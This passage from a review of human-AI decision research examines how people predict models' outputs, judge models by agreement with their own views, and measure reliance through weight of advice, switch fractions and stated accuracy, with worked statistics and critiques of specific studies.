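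Some people can predict an algorithm's behaviour accurately without understanding its objective. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026), 8 per cent of participants predicted an algorithm's behaviour with at least 80 per cent accuracy, although their idea of its objective had little or nothing in common with the real one. Participants whose idea matched completely averaged 97.5 per cent accuracy, which suggests that people find it harder to discover what an algorithm does than to apply that knowledge.

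To test the strategy more directly, we can check how well the formulas predict each person's individual answers, including the wrong ones. For every answer, take the probability that the formulas gave to the label the person actually chose. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −ln of these probabilities, so lower is better. A formula with more adjustable settings can fit any set of answers more closely, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a penalty for this. For 18 answers and *q* fitted settings,

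BIC = 2 × 18 × NLL + *q* ln 18

Each setting adds 2.89 to the BIC, and lower is again better. A coin flip gives every answer a probability of one half, so its NLL is ln 2, or 0.693. It has no settings to fit, so its BIC is 2 × 18 × ln 2, or 24.95. The other scores below are the published averages for participants without explanations.

| Account of a person's answers | Fitted settings | NLL | BIC |
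|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0 | 0.69 | 24.95 |
| Sensitive-features categorization | 3 | 0.47 | 26.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 2 | 0.58 | 26.7 |
| Decision tree | 2 | 0.61 | 27.7 |

On NLL alone, the CoAX strategy is clearly ahead. Its NLL of 0.47 means that it typically assigned a probability of 63 per cent to the answer a person gave, compared with 56 per cent for the nearest-neighbour program and 50 per cent for the coin flip. After the penalty, its lead over nearest neighbours shrinks to 0.7 points, or odds of about 1.4 to 1 for a single session, and the coin flip scores better than both.

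This means that 18 answers are too few to justify fitting three settings to each person, not that people were guessing at random, since their accuracy as a group was above 50 per cent. In the sister study, with 40 answers per person, random guessing has a BIC of 55.5. That study's cognitive model, also with three fitted settings, did better, scoring between 48.8 and 54.1 depending on the table and the explanation. But it describes people who had learned from explanations, so we can't infer from its success how people reason from outputs alone.

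For the CoAX results, Bin Rawshan and colleagues say that they kept the strategy with the lowest BIC for each session. If random guessing, with a BIC of 24.95, had been one of the candidates, no session could have scored higher, so the average couldn't be 26.0. Either they scored random guessing differently, or the average includes poor fits for people they had classed as guessers. In both cases, the 14.2 per cent depends on a scoring choice that they don't describe clearly.

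The researchers judged the fit on the same 18 answers they had used to adjust the settings. Participants without explanations gave 36 test answers in each session, so the researchers could run a better test with their existing data by fitting the settings to half of those answers and trying to predict the other half.

### Real and simulated participants

Bin Rawshan and colleagues also used their formulas to create 50 simulated participants for each type of explanation, with settings drawn from those they had fitted to people. The simulated participants learned from the training cases and then labelled the test cases. The table shows how often the real and simulated participants who saw no explanations chose the same label as the model.

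| Table | People | Simulated participants | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 68.4% | 60.5% | +7.9 |
| Wine Quality | 61.3% | 64.8% | −3.5 |
| Forest Cover Type | 58.0% | 55.8% | +2.2 |

The researchers report a correlation of 0.988 between the accuracy of human and simulated participants. That figure includes the conditions with explanations, where accuracy varied much more, so it is weak evidence that the simulation matches people who saw only outputs. Those people did best on Adult Income, while the simulated participants did best on Wine Quality.

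Knowledge of the subject could explain why people did so much better on Adult Income. Its five features are age, years of education, marital status, sex and capital gains. Most adults have some idea of how these relate to income, whereas the simulated participants had only the training cases. Few people have a similar idea about sulphates, or about how the shade on a hillside relates to the trees growing there.

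An experiment comparing a familiar topic with an unfamiliar one supports this explanation. Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, showed 177 people 16 decisions by an AI system, with explanations, and asked them to predict its decisions on 16 new cases. The system judged either whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving or whether a chemical was safe to handle. People predicted its decisions more accurately for alcohol, the familiar topic. In a later experiment, the system's decisions were wrong, and people predicted them less accurately for alcohol than for chemicals. Knowing the topic therefore helps people anticipate a model only if the model behaves as they expect. A reasonably accurate income model probably behaves as they expect, at least in associating education with higher pay.

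The type of feature could also matter. Adult Income includes categories such as marital status and sex, while participants saw only numerical features in the other two tables. In *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022), 127 volunteers used a mixture of categories and numbers to predict an app's decisions about drivers and alcohol. They understood explanations about categories, such as whether a person had eaten, more readily than explanations about numbers, such as body weight. If categories are also easier to learn from outputs alone, the model's predictions on Adult Income would be easier to anticipate even for someone who knew nothing about incomes.

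Part of the gap could also come from the simulation, because the researchers used the same distribution of settings for all three tables, and people may remember or compare cases differently depending on the subject. With only about 16 people per table, a few of the 7.9 points could be due to chance.

Researchers could separate these explanations by showing one group income records with the real column names and another group the same records with neutral names such as "Feature A". If knowledge of the subject explains the gap, people should lose much of their advantage when the names are hidden. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) examines a similar problem with large language models that stand in for human participants in text classification. When the class names were visible, explanations made only a limited difference to how well the language models predicted another model's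 labels. The paper hypothesizes that the language models relied mainly on what they already knew about the task. People may behave differently, but the result is a reason to be careful with baselines measured on familiar subjects.

### More training cases and more features

Bin Rawshan and colleagues used simulated participants to explore how accuracy changes with the number of training cases and the number of features, which would be expensive to test on people. They varied the number of training cases from one to 13 in one simulation and the number of features from one to nine in another, using wine and forest data and 100 simulated participants per condition. They present the results as hypotheses for future studies.

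When simulated participants had no explanations at the test, their accuracy rose with more training cases and then levelled off. If people behave similarly, they would eventually learn very little more from seeing further outputs. However, the simulated participants always use the same strategy, whereas a real person might notice after 30 cases that two features matter in combination and start to improve again.

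Accuracy without explanations fell as the number of features in the table grew. This differs from the previous section's finding, which was about how many features a person attends to. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest information overload as a possible reason. Overload could well affect people, but the formulas don't make simulated participants tire or lose track when a table has more columns.

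Another explanation is that, with only ten training cases, the formulas can rank an irrelevant feature above a useful one because it happens to separate the two labels. Suppose the model gave each label to five of the ten cases, and the features are independent and roughly normally distributed. Each irrelevant feature then has roughly a 5 per cent chance of reaching a *t* of 2.3. The chance that at least one does so is about 19 per cent with four irrelevant features and about 34 per cent with eight. People who look for columns that seem to separate the labels run the same risk, even if they never feel overloaded.

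## Treating agreement with one's own view as a sign that the model is right

Someone who has seen few of a model's labels still has their own opinion about the case. They can use it to predict the model's output, by assuming the model will give the same answer they would. They can also use it to judge the model, trusting it more when its output often matches their answer.

Expecting a model to share one's view and grading it by whether it does are separate habits, though both put a person's own judgement in the place of something they don't know. The expectation comes before the output and concerns what the model will predict, while the grading comes after and concerns whether the model is any good. A person can have one habit without the other. For example, someone who assumes that a wine model works nothing like their own reasoning won't expect it to share their hunches, but may still lose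 faith in it after a run of disagreements.

### Expecting the model to judge as one would oneself

When we know nothing about a stranger's beliefs, we tend to assume that they resemble ours. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people make the same assumption about an AI system, and that an explanation then corrects it. They express this with Bayes' rule:

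P(*c* | *e*, *x*) ∝ p(*e* | *c*, *x*) × P(*c* | *x*)

Here *x* is the case, *c* is a label the model might give and *e* is the explanation. The factor p(*c* | *x*) is how strongly the person expects label *c* before seeing any explanation, which on this theory reflects their own view of the case. The other factor, p(*e* | *c*, *x*), is high if the explanation resembles the one they would have given for that label. Without an explanation, only the first factor remains, so the person has only their own view to go on.

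The researchers tested the theory on 89 photographs, of which the image classifier ResNet-50 had labelled 30 correctly and 59 wrongly. For each photograph, participants saw the true label and one alternative, and guessed which the model had chosen. When the model was wrong, the alternative was its wrong label. The 41 participants who saw no explanations picked the true label in 73 per cent of trials.

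As the theory predicts, participants mostly expected the model to choose the label they would choose, so they were poor at predicting its answers. Even if they picked the true label for all 30 photographs that the model got right, they matched the model on only 61 per cent of the 89 photographs. If they picked the true label equally often whether the model was right or wrong, they matched it on about 43 per cent, which is worse than a coin flip.

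The 73 per cent could instead reflect a belief that computers are good at recognising objects. On an easy photograph, a person who expects the model to be right and a person who expects it to share their view choose the same label. When someone is unsure, the two expectations lead to different levels of confidence. If I am 55 per cent confident that a blurry object is a toaster, and I think the model is nearly always right, I should be about 55 per cent confident that its label is "toaster". If I project my own decision onto the model, I should be much more confident. Participants only chose a label, so we can't tell from their answers which expectation they held.

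Another 46 participants also saw a saliency map, which marks the parts of a photograph that most influenced the model. Separate groups outlined the regions they considered important for each label, and Yang and colleagues used the similarity between outlines and maps to calculate how far each map should shift people's guesses. Across the photographs, the calculated rates at which guesses would match the model's answer correlated at 0.86 with the actual rates. This supports the theory's account of explanations more than its account of projection. The researchers set P(*c* | *x*) to the average answer of the 41 people who saw no explanations, so the formula would have fitted equally well whatever had produced those answers.

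Yang and colleagues note that the theory still needs testing on tabular data. People can only project a view they have, so projection should matter more for income records than for wine chemistry. If familiarity with the subject helped people predict the income model's outputs in the CoAX experiment, projection may be the reason. But those people also saw the model's labels for their training cases, and the photograph experiment doesn't show how quickly such feedback would replace the expectations they had projected.

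### What agreement reveals about a model's accuracy

Suppose a person sees a model's predictions but isn't told its accuracy and never learns the true outcomes. To decide how far to trust the model, they can only count how often its predictions match their own.

Let *a* be the probability that the person is right and *b* the probability that the model is right. There are two possible labels, and for now the two err independently, meaning that the model is no more likely to err on cases the person gets wrong than on the rest. They agree when both are right, which has a probability of *ab*. They also agree when both are wrong, since with two labels there is only one wrong answer to give, and this has a probability of (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). So:

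agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

A person who is right 65 per cent of the time agrees with an 80 per cent accurate model on 0.65 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.20, or 59 per cent of cases. With a 60 per cent accurate model, the figure is 0.65 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.40, or 53 per cent. A 20-point difference in accuracy therefore produces only a 6-point difference in agreement. In general, the difference in agreement is the difference in accuracy multiplied by 2*a* − 1, where *a* is the person's own accuracy. The multiplier is 0.3 for this person. For someone who is guessing, *a* is 0.5 and the multiplier is zero, so they agree with every model on half the cases.

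Few people would notice a difference of 6 percentage points. Over 20 cases, the better model would agree with this person 11.8 times on average and the worse one 10.6 times. If the person saw 20 cases from each, the worse model would agree with them more often than the better one about three times in ten. The difference between the rates would reach two standard errors at roughly 550 cases from each model.

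Counting agreements also makes good models look worse than they are. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2019) uses the formula to describe a judge who counts the adviser as right whenever the two agree. To this judge, the 80 per cent model looks 59 per cent accurate. Even a perfect model would look only 65 per cent accurate, because it would agree with the judge only when the judge was right. So the judge can never discover that the model is more accurate than they are.

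A more careful judge could correct for this by solving the formula for *b*:

*b* = (agreement − (1 − *a*)) / (2*a* − 1)

But this requires knowing *a*, and people can be badly wrong about their own accuracy. Suppose the person who is right 65 per cent of the time thinks they are right 90 per cent of the time. They would infer from 59 per cent agreement that the model is right 61 per cent of the time, and conclude that they should trust themselves over a model that is much more accurate than they are.

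Pescetelli and Yeung argue that people can judge an adviser better by using their confidence in their own answers. If I am 80 per cent sure of an answer and an adviser disagrees, there is still a 20 per cent chance that the adviser is right, so I should count the disagreement against the adviser, but less than if I were certain. Agreement is also more informative when I feel sure. If the person above is right on 90 per cent of the cases where they feel sure, they will agree with the better model on 74 per cent of those cases and with the worse one on 58 per cent, a difference of 16 points instead of 6. This depends on confident answers being right more often than unsure ones.

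### When the person and the model make the same mistakes

Independence is a strong assumption for tables. The low-earning married graduate in the earlier example could mislead a person and a model alike. Let *j* be the share of cases that both get wrong. Then:

agreement = *a* + *b* − 1 + 2*j*

If both accuracies stay fixed, each extra percentage point of shared errors raises agreement by two points. The table shows this for the person who is right 65 per cent of the time.

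| Model's accuracy | Cases both get wrong | Agreement | Shared answer is right | Model is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 45% | 100% | 64% |
| 80% | 7% (independent) | 59% | 88% | 68% |
| 80% | 20% | 85% | 76% | 100% |
| 60% | 14% (independent) | 53% | 74% | 45% |
| 60% | 35% | 95% | 63% | 0% |

The model in the last row repeats all of the person's mistakes and makes a few more, yet it agrees with the person 95 per cent of the time. The model in the first row agrees with them only 45 per cent of the time, although it is right on every case they get wrong. Someone who judges models by how often they share their view would much prefer the worse model, and would distrust the one that could correct all their mistakes.

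Frequent agreement also makes each agreement weaker evidence that the answer is right. When the model with 80 per cent accuracy shares none of the person's errors, every answer they agree on is right. When it shares as many as possible, only 76 per cent of the answers they agree on are right.

### Do people grade by agreement?

To test whether people treat agreement as a sign that an adviser is right, researchers have to vary how often the adviser agrees with them while holding its accuracy constant. Pescetelli and Yeung did this with 46 participants who judged which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots. The program adjusted the difficulty so that each person was right about 71 per cent of the time. After each answer, participants heard a second opinion from one of four virtual advisers, each with a woman's face and voice, and could then revise their answer. Two advisers were right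 about 80 per cent of the time and two about 60 per cent. Within each pair, one agreed with the participant on about 80 per cent of trials and the other on about 60 per cent.

One adviser often agreed with the participant but was often wrong. In ten typical encounters, the participant was right seven times, and this adviser agreed on 5.5 of those and on 2.5 of the three that the participant got wrong. An answer they shared was right 69 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 70 per cent for the participant's answers in general, so this adviser's agreement was no sign that the participant was right. The accurate adviser who often disagreed was far more useful, because an answer the participant shared with her was right 92 per cent of the time.

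Half the participants got no feedback on individual answers. They gave higher trust ratings to advisers who agreed with them more often, and their ratings showed no effect of accuracy. Accurate advisers did change these participants' confidence somewhat more than inaccurate ones, so the participants had picked up a little more about accuracy than they reported.

In another experiment, also with 46 people, the advisers' errors were independent of the participants' errors. By the formula, someone who is right 71 per cent of the time should agree with an 80 per cent adviser about 62 times in 100 and with a 60 per cent adviser about 54 times. Participants met each adviser 100 times, and those who received no feedback were influenced more by the more accurate advisers. People may therefore be able to detect a small difference in agreement over many encounters, but these advisers also indicated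 how sure they were, which gave participants another cue.

The effect of agreement also depended on how confident people were. Pescetelli and Yeung gave another group three advisers who were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall. One agreed more often when the participant felt sure, one more often when the participant felt unsure, and one equally often in both cases. Participants who got no feedback put the most trust in the adviser who agreed more often when they felt sure, though this adviser's lead was statistically reliable only over the one who agreed equally often in both cases.

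In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) studied the same question using a model and tabular data instead of dots and humanlike advisers. For each speed date, their 301 participants saw 22 features, such as the two people's ages and one dater's rating of the other's attractiveness, and predicted whether that dater wanted to meet again. They then saw a model's prediction and answered again. For the first 20 dates, people in a pilot study had felt confident in their answers and mostly agreed with one another.

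The researchers wrote the model's predictions by hand for three groups. The model was right on 14 of the 20 dates in every group, but it matched the majority view from the pilot on 8, 14 or all 20 dates, depending on the group. The majority had also been right on 14 dates. The model that always matched it therefore made the same six mistakes, while the model that matched it least was right on those six dates.

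Ten harder dates followed, and everyone saw the same model predictions for them. Participants whose model had agreed with them most were more likely to switch from their own answer to the model's than those whose model had agreed least (a difference of 0.49 standard deviations). This held whether the model was right or wrong. They also rated their model as more accurate, although all three models had the same accuracy. This is fairly direct evidence that people judge a model on tabular data by how often it agrees with them, and so prefer one they can learn less from.

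A later experiment by Lu and Yin kept the amount of agreement roughly constant and varied whether it came on dates people felt sure about. Disagreements on dates people felt sure about reduced their reliance on the model when the agreements had also come on such dates, but made no detectable difference when people had agreed with the model mainly while unsure. This result is less secure because the groups ended up with different amounts of agreement, and Lu and Yin evened them out by analysing only the 308 of 402 participants who had agreed with the model on at most 8 of 12 dates. Selecting people by their answers partly undoes the random assignment.

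Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, found that an algorithm's earlier agreement with people had little or no effect on how much they relied on it. Homophily here means deferring more to a source that seems similar to oneself. The 493 participants read records of defendants sentenced in Pennsylvania between 2004 and 2006 and predicted whether police would rearrest them within three years. Of the first 15 records, ten were hard cases on which two real algorithms gave opposite predictions. By switching between the algorithms, the researchers made the advice match the participant's prediction on nine, five or one of the ten. On 15 further records, the three groups followed the algorithm about equally often. Among people without outcome feedback, those with five matches switched to the algorithm's answer slightly more than those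 with one, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Paying people twice as much for one kind of correct prediction as for the other also made no detectable difference to reliance.

The formula suggests one reason the two studies differ. Participants in the rearrest study were right on only 45 per cent of the hard records. At that accuracy, agreement carries almost no information about an algorithm, and people who felt unsure on those records had good reason to ignore it. Lu and Yin arranged agreement on cases where people felt confident. The results may also differ because Fogliato and colleagues showed a probability with each prediction and told participants that these probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that they matched the real rates of rearrest. Participants therefore had something besides agreement to judge the algorithm by. With about 80 people for each combination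 of agreement and feedback, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

People whose algorithm had agreed with them more often were more confident in their own predictions, but only when they got no outcome feedback.

People also respond to agreement that doesn't involve their own view. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), Mishra, Holstein and colleagues asked 240 participants to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that combined a photograph with a table of specifications. Some participants also saw the system's separate assessments from the photograph alone and the specifications alone. Participants followed the combined advice more when they saw that these assessments agreed, but seeing them disagree did not change how much they followed it.

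The researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was right 75 per cent of the time in both situations. Outside an experiment, the response would often be sensible. If two independent assessments of a yes-or-no question are each right 75 per cent of the time, they are right in 90 per cent of the cases where they agree. The car study differs from most tabular prediction because half the evidence was a picture and the agreement was between two parts of a system instead of between a person and a model. It does suggest that flattery isn't the only reason agreement persuades people.

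### What outcome feedback changes

A person who learns the true outcomes can count how often a model is right instead of how often it agrees with their own view. Over 20 cases from each model, the model with 80 per cent accuracy would get more right than the one with 60 per cent about nine times in ten. The person in the earlier example would rank the two correctly only about six times in ten by counting agreements.

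After the first 20 dates, Lu and Yin told another 466 participants that the model had been right on either 50 or 80 per cent of those dates. How much participants relied on the model for the later dates then depended on this figure, and the amount of earlier agreement no longer had a clear effect. When the figure was 80 per cent, people whose views had matched the model's less seemed to follow it slightly more, though this difference wasn't statistically reliable.

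Lu and Yin suggest that these people had begun to doubt themselves. That would be a sound inference. Once the model's accuracy is known, the formula turns agreement into evidence about the person:

*a* = (agreement − (1 − *b*)) / (2*b* − 1)

With a model that is right 80 per cent of the time, 50 per cent agreement implies that the person was guessing, and 80 per cent agreement implies that they were always right. (Both figures assume independent errors, which the researchers' hand-written predictions didn't have.)

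Feedback on individual cases doesn't fully remove the appeal of agreement. In Pescetelli and Yeung's dots experiment, half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. They came to trust accurate advisers more, but they still gave extra trust to advisers who agreed with them. When the advisers differed only in when they agreed, feedback partly reversed participants' preference among them, and participants put the most trust in the adviser who agreed with them when they were unsure. That adviser was also the most useful, because agreement helps most when someone might otherwise abandon a correct answer.

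Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, found that people still preferred models similar to themselves after practising with feedback. Their experiments, with 901 participants in total, used speed dates, COMPAS records and photographs of faces whose age participants had to judge. They built three kinds of model with equal accuracy. One made mistakes on the cases that most people get wrong, another on the cases that most people get right, and the third at random. Participants practised on 25 cases, learning after each one whether they and the model had been right, and then judged 25 more without feedback.

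People rated the models with humanlike errors as more accurate, more useful and more predictable. They were also more likely to defer to a model that contradicted them if its errors were humanlike. They were wrong about the accuracy, but deferring made some sense. In the table above, the model with 80 per cent accuracy is right in 64 per cent of disagreements if it shares none of the person's errors, and in all of them if it shares as many as it can. A model that errs only on hard cases is seldom wrong when it contradicts someone on an easy one. Shared errors make deferring safer only if the model is more accurate than the person, as the models in the experiment probably were for most participants. If the model is less accurate, sharing errors makes it less likely to be right when the two disagree.

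The models with unfamiliar errors still changed more decisions overall, because they contradicted people more often. They also improved people's accuracy slightly more, but less than they could have, since people rejected much of their correct advice. People may have rejected some of that advice because of the kind of errors the models made, more than because of how often the models agreed with them. A model seems incompetent when it gets a case wrong that almost everyone finds obvious, and feedback shows people that it did.

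In the rearrest study, people who learned the outcomes relied on the algorithm less. Among those whose algorithm had rarely matched them, the share of final predictions that agreed with it fell from 76 to 66 per cent. The practice records may explain this. Two-thirds of them were hard, and on each of those the algorithm gave either the participant's own answer, which was right 45 per cent of the time, or the opposite one. It therefore can't have been right on much more than half of the hard records. The same algorithms were right 66 per cent of the time on defendants in general, so the feedback was correct for the practice records but made the algorithm seem less accurate than it generally was.

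Without feedback, people can fail to notice that an adviser is always wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had people answer 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discuss five of them with an AI chatbot that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. When people got feedback after each conversation, a chatbot that had always argued for the right answer persuaded them 67 per cent of the time, and one that had always argued for the wrong answer persuaded them 21 per cent of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, so people did not learn to resist the chatbot that had always been wrong.

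Agreement could hardly have helped them. Students who tried the questions beforehand were right 47 per cent of the time. At that accuracy, a person would agree with an adviser that is always right on 47 per cent of the questions and with one that is always wrong on 53 per cent. (Participants discussed mainly questions on which they had felt sure, so their own rates may have differed.)

The task differs greatly from reading a row of data and a predicted label, because the chatbot could argue, answer objections and flatter. Jones and colleagues found it much more persuasive than a one-line hint giving the answer. The hint is closer to a model's output alone. However, a good track record did not increase the chatbot's influence significantly more than it increased the hint's, so people may learn from outcomes in much the same way whether or not the adviser gives reasons.

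### When the inference is reasonable

Agreement is useful evidence that a model is right if the person judges well above chance, knows roughly how well they judge, and makes different mistakes from the model. Lu and Yin add that the model should perform about equally well on cases where the person feels sure and cases where they don't. Otherwise the person could learn to trust the model on easy cases and then rely on it when it is wrong on hard ones, where they most want help.

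A person's agreement with a model is evidence that the model is right if the person judges better than chance and doesn't tend to make the same errors as the model. Commonly used tabular datasets tend to fail one of these conditions. A layperson reading five chemical values may do little better than guess at a wine's quality, so their agreement with the model is weak evidence. On income records, people probably do better than chance, but they may sometimes agree with the model because both make the same error. Agreement is more informative when the person has different evidence from the model. For example, someone who has tasted the wine will make mistakes for different reasons than a model that has only its chemical measurements.

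Lu and Yin recommend letting people test themselves on past cases, with feedback, so that they learn how accurate they are. This would give them a value for *a* in the formula. But if they were also shown the model's predictions for those cases, they could count its mistakes directly instead of inferring its accuracy from agreement.

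## How far people move toward an output

Trust in a model affects a decision only if the person changes their answer. When the output is a number, the weight of advice measures how far their answer moves toward it. Suppose someone prices an apartment at $800,000, sees that the model predicts $1,000,000, and settles on $900,000. The model's prediction was $200,000 above their first estimate and they moved $100,000 toward it, so their weight of advice is 0.5.

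If *f* is the first estimate, *m* the model's output and *e* the final estimate, then:

weight of advice = (*e* − *f*) / (*m* − *f*)

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the model's. It is 0 if they keep their first estimate and 1 if they adopt the model's. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used this measure for apartment prices and found no evidence that showing people the model's formula changed how far they moved.

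### Where weight of advice breaks down

If the person's first estimate is also $1,000,000, the formula divides by zero. Researchers have to drop the case, and they don't learn what the person would have done if the model's prediction had been different.

A first estimate that is very close to the model's output can also distort a person's average weight of advice. Suppose the output is $1,000,000 and the person lowers their estimate from $990,000 to $970,000. They moved $20,000 away from an output that was only $10,000 off, so their weight of advice is −2. If their weight on each of nine other apartments was 0.5, this case halves their average to 0.25. Researchers can reduce the distortion by treating values below 0 as 0 and values above 1 as 1. They can also add up the movements toward the model, subtract any movements away, and divide by the sum of the initial distances. If the other nine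 outputs were each $200,000 away, the second method gives $880,000 / $1,810,000, or 0.49.

People who use the output differently can also have the same average. Someone who always moves halfway to the model's price has an average of 0.5, and so does someone who adopts half of the model's prices and ignores the rest.

Nor does the weight show whether moving helped. If the apartment above sold for $850,000, the person was $50,000 too low before seeing the output and $50,000 too high afterwards. How far they should move depends on how accurate each side is. If both make independent errors that average out to zero, the weight that keeps the average squared error lowest is

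σ_f² / (σ_f² + σ_m²)

where σ_f and σ_m are the typical sizes of the person's and the model's errors. For a person whose errors are typically twice as large as the model's, the best weight is 4/5. Meeting that model halfway would give it too little influence.

### Switching and agreeing

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) uses two measures for labels. The agreement fraction is the share of all cases in which the person's final answer matches the model's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the model's answer.

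Suppose a person judges 20 cases, agrees with the model on 13 at first and switches to its prediction on three of the other seven. Their agreement fraction is 16/20, or 80 per cent, and their switch fraction is 3/7, or 43 per cent. Another person who agrees on 16 cases at first and never switches also has an agreement fraction of 80 per cent, but their switch fraction is 0/4, or zero.

The switch fraction is weight of advice applied to labels. If we code the two labels as 0 and 1, switching has a weight of 1 and keeping the first answer has a weight of 0. When the person and the model agree at the start, the weight is again undefined because it requires dividing by zero. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance in the same way, as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own.

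Guo and colleagues also separate how often people switch to the model's answer from how well they choose when to switch. They use the term discrimination loss for the score that people lose by switching on the wrong cases. Suppose two people each disagree with a model on ten cases, the model is right on six of them, and each person switches on five. Both have a switch fraction of 50 per cent, but someone who switches only where the model is right finishes with nine correct answers, while someone who switches on the four cases they originally had right and on one where the model is right finishes with one.

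### Answering first or seeing the output first

All of these measures except the agreement fraction require the person to answer before seeing the output. Researchers usually ask for this first answer, but Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues note in *AI-Assisted Decision-making* (2022) that in practice people often see the output as soon as they see the case. The two situations may involve different kinds of reasoning. In advice-taking, a person already has an answer and decides how far to revise it. In anchoring, the person starts from the output and may adjust too little away from it.

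We can't calculate a weight of advice when a person sees the apartment's predicted price from the start, because we don't know what they would have answered without it. If the prediction is $1,000,000 and they answer $900,000, they might have moved halfway from $800,000, or they might have answered $900,000 anyway.

A high rate of agreement with labels is just as ambiguous, because people can agree with a model often without seeing its output. By the formula in the previous section, a person who is right 70 per cent of the time on their own and a model that is right 80 per cent of the time will agree on 62 per cent of cases if their errors are independent. If the person also makes every mistake the model makes, they will agree on 90 per cent.

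Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Passing the Buck to AI*, asked 810 volunteers to judge whether ten statements about nutrition were facts or myths. Participants could click to see a verdict that ChatGPT had produced earlier, then click again for its explanation. Their answers matched ChatGPT's on 83 per cent of the statements where they looked at the verdict and on 67 per cent of those where they didn't.

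Participants chose when to look, so the 16-point difference doesn't measure the effect of looking. If they looked mainly when they were unsure, they would have agreed with the verdict less often on those statements without seeing it, and the real effect would be larger. The difference was larger when the verdict was wrong. In those cases, participants judged the statement correctly 23 per cent of the time if they looked and 57 per cent if they didn't. When the verdict was correct, the figures were 90 and 84 per cent. Participants who looked usually opened the explanation as well, so the verdict alone may not have caused all of these differences.

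To measure how far an output moves people who see it at once, researchers need a comparison group that judges the same cases without it. Tejeda and colleagues included this comparison and a version in which people answered before seeing the output. Participants identified everyday objects in noisy photographs with help from one of three image classifiers. When the output was on the screen from the start, they were right on 57, 62 and 68 per cent of photographs, depending on the classifier, compared with 56, 61 and 65 per cent when they answered first. The researchers found no evidence of a difference between the two versions, but with only 20 to 25 people for each classifier, they could have missed a difference of several percentage points.

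Researchers disagree about whether asking people for a first answer helps. Tejeda and colleagues cite work from 2019 arguing that it encourages people to think for themselves, and Mei and colleagues list it among the effective ways to reduce over-reliance. But Tejeda and colleagues also cite another experiment, from 2021, that also found no difference in overall performance. Both sides could be right, since people who commit to an answer may follow fewer wrong outputs but also fewer right ones, which would leave their accuracy about the same.

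### Stated and observed accuracy

Yin and colleagues tested how telling people a model's accuracy changes how much they rely on it when its predictions come without reasons. In their first experiment, 1,994 online workers judged 40 speed dates, answering before and after they saw the model's prediction, as in Lu and Yin's later study. Some had read that the model was right on 60, 70, 90 or 95 per cent of a large set of earlier cases, while others had read nothing about its accuracy. All saw the same predictions. After 20 dates, participants saw how many they and the model had each judged correctly. The model's score was 16 for everyone.

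Before that screen appeared, participants who had read that the model was 90 or 95 per cent accurate followed it more than those who had read a lower figure or none. Stated accuracy accounted for 6.1 per cent of the variation in switch fractions. Over the next 20 dates, its share fell to 1.4 per cent. Half the participants earned an extra ten cents for each correct answer, which made no detectable difference.

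Participants followed the model more after they learned its accuracy on the first 20 dates, even if they had expected 95 per cent and the actual figure was 80. Yin and colleagues suggest that people compare the model's observed accuracy with their own. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done as well as the model on those dates, so nearly everyone learned that it was better than they were. Some participants had done better than the model's stated accuracy of 60 per cent but worse than its actual 80 per cent. If they had been comparing themselves with the stated figure, they should have followed the model less, but their switch fractions rose by 15 points with flat pay and 11 points with bonuses. Some of the increase could have come from practice with the task, because there was no group that didn't see the feedback.

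In a second experiment with 757 people, the model was right on either 11 or all 20 of the first dates. When it was right on all 20, people followed it more if they had read that its accuracy was 90 per cent rather than 60. When it was right on only 11, the stated accuracy had no detectable effect. This was sensible, because a model that is right 90 per cent of the time would get 11 or fewer right out of 20 only about six times in 100,000, so these participants had good reason to think that the stated figure didn't apply to their cases. A score of 16 or fewer would be much weaker evidence, since it would happen about 13 per cent of the time.

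In the third experiment, 1,042 people saw the same predictions for the last 20 dates, but the model's earlier record varied. A better record led people to follow the model more, whether they had read that its accuracy was 50 or 90 per cent. The stated accuracy still mattered after a record of 11 out of 20, unlike in the second experiment. Yin and colleagues think the second experiment's gap, between 60 and 90 per cent, was too narrow to reveal this effect.

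### A confidence score beside the label

A confidence score describes a single prediction, unlike a model's accuracy, which describes its predictions in general. Evidence on how confidence scores affect reliance is mixed. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) cites a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which people predicting others' incomes trusted a model more on the cases where its confidence was high.

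Rechkemmer and Yin's own experiment gave a different result. Participants judged 40 speed dates and saw the model's label with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The researchers varied the level of the scores, the model's stated accuracy and its observed accuracy across eight groups. Higher confidence made people think the model was more likely to be right, but had no reliable effect on how willing they were to follow it or how much they said they trusted it. Stated and observed accuracy both affected all three measures.

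The difference may come from what people could compare. Rechkemmer and Yin varied confidence between groups, so each participant saw a model with either generally high or generally low confidence. Someone who sees 0.9 on nearly every row can't use it to tell the safer predictions from the riskier ones. The earlier finding was about confidence that varied from case to case, which makes a low score easy to notice.

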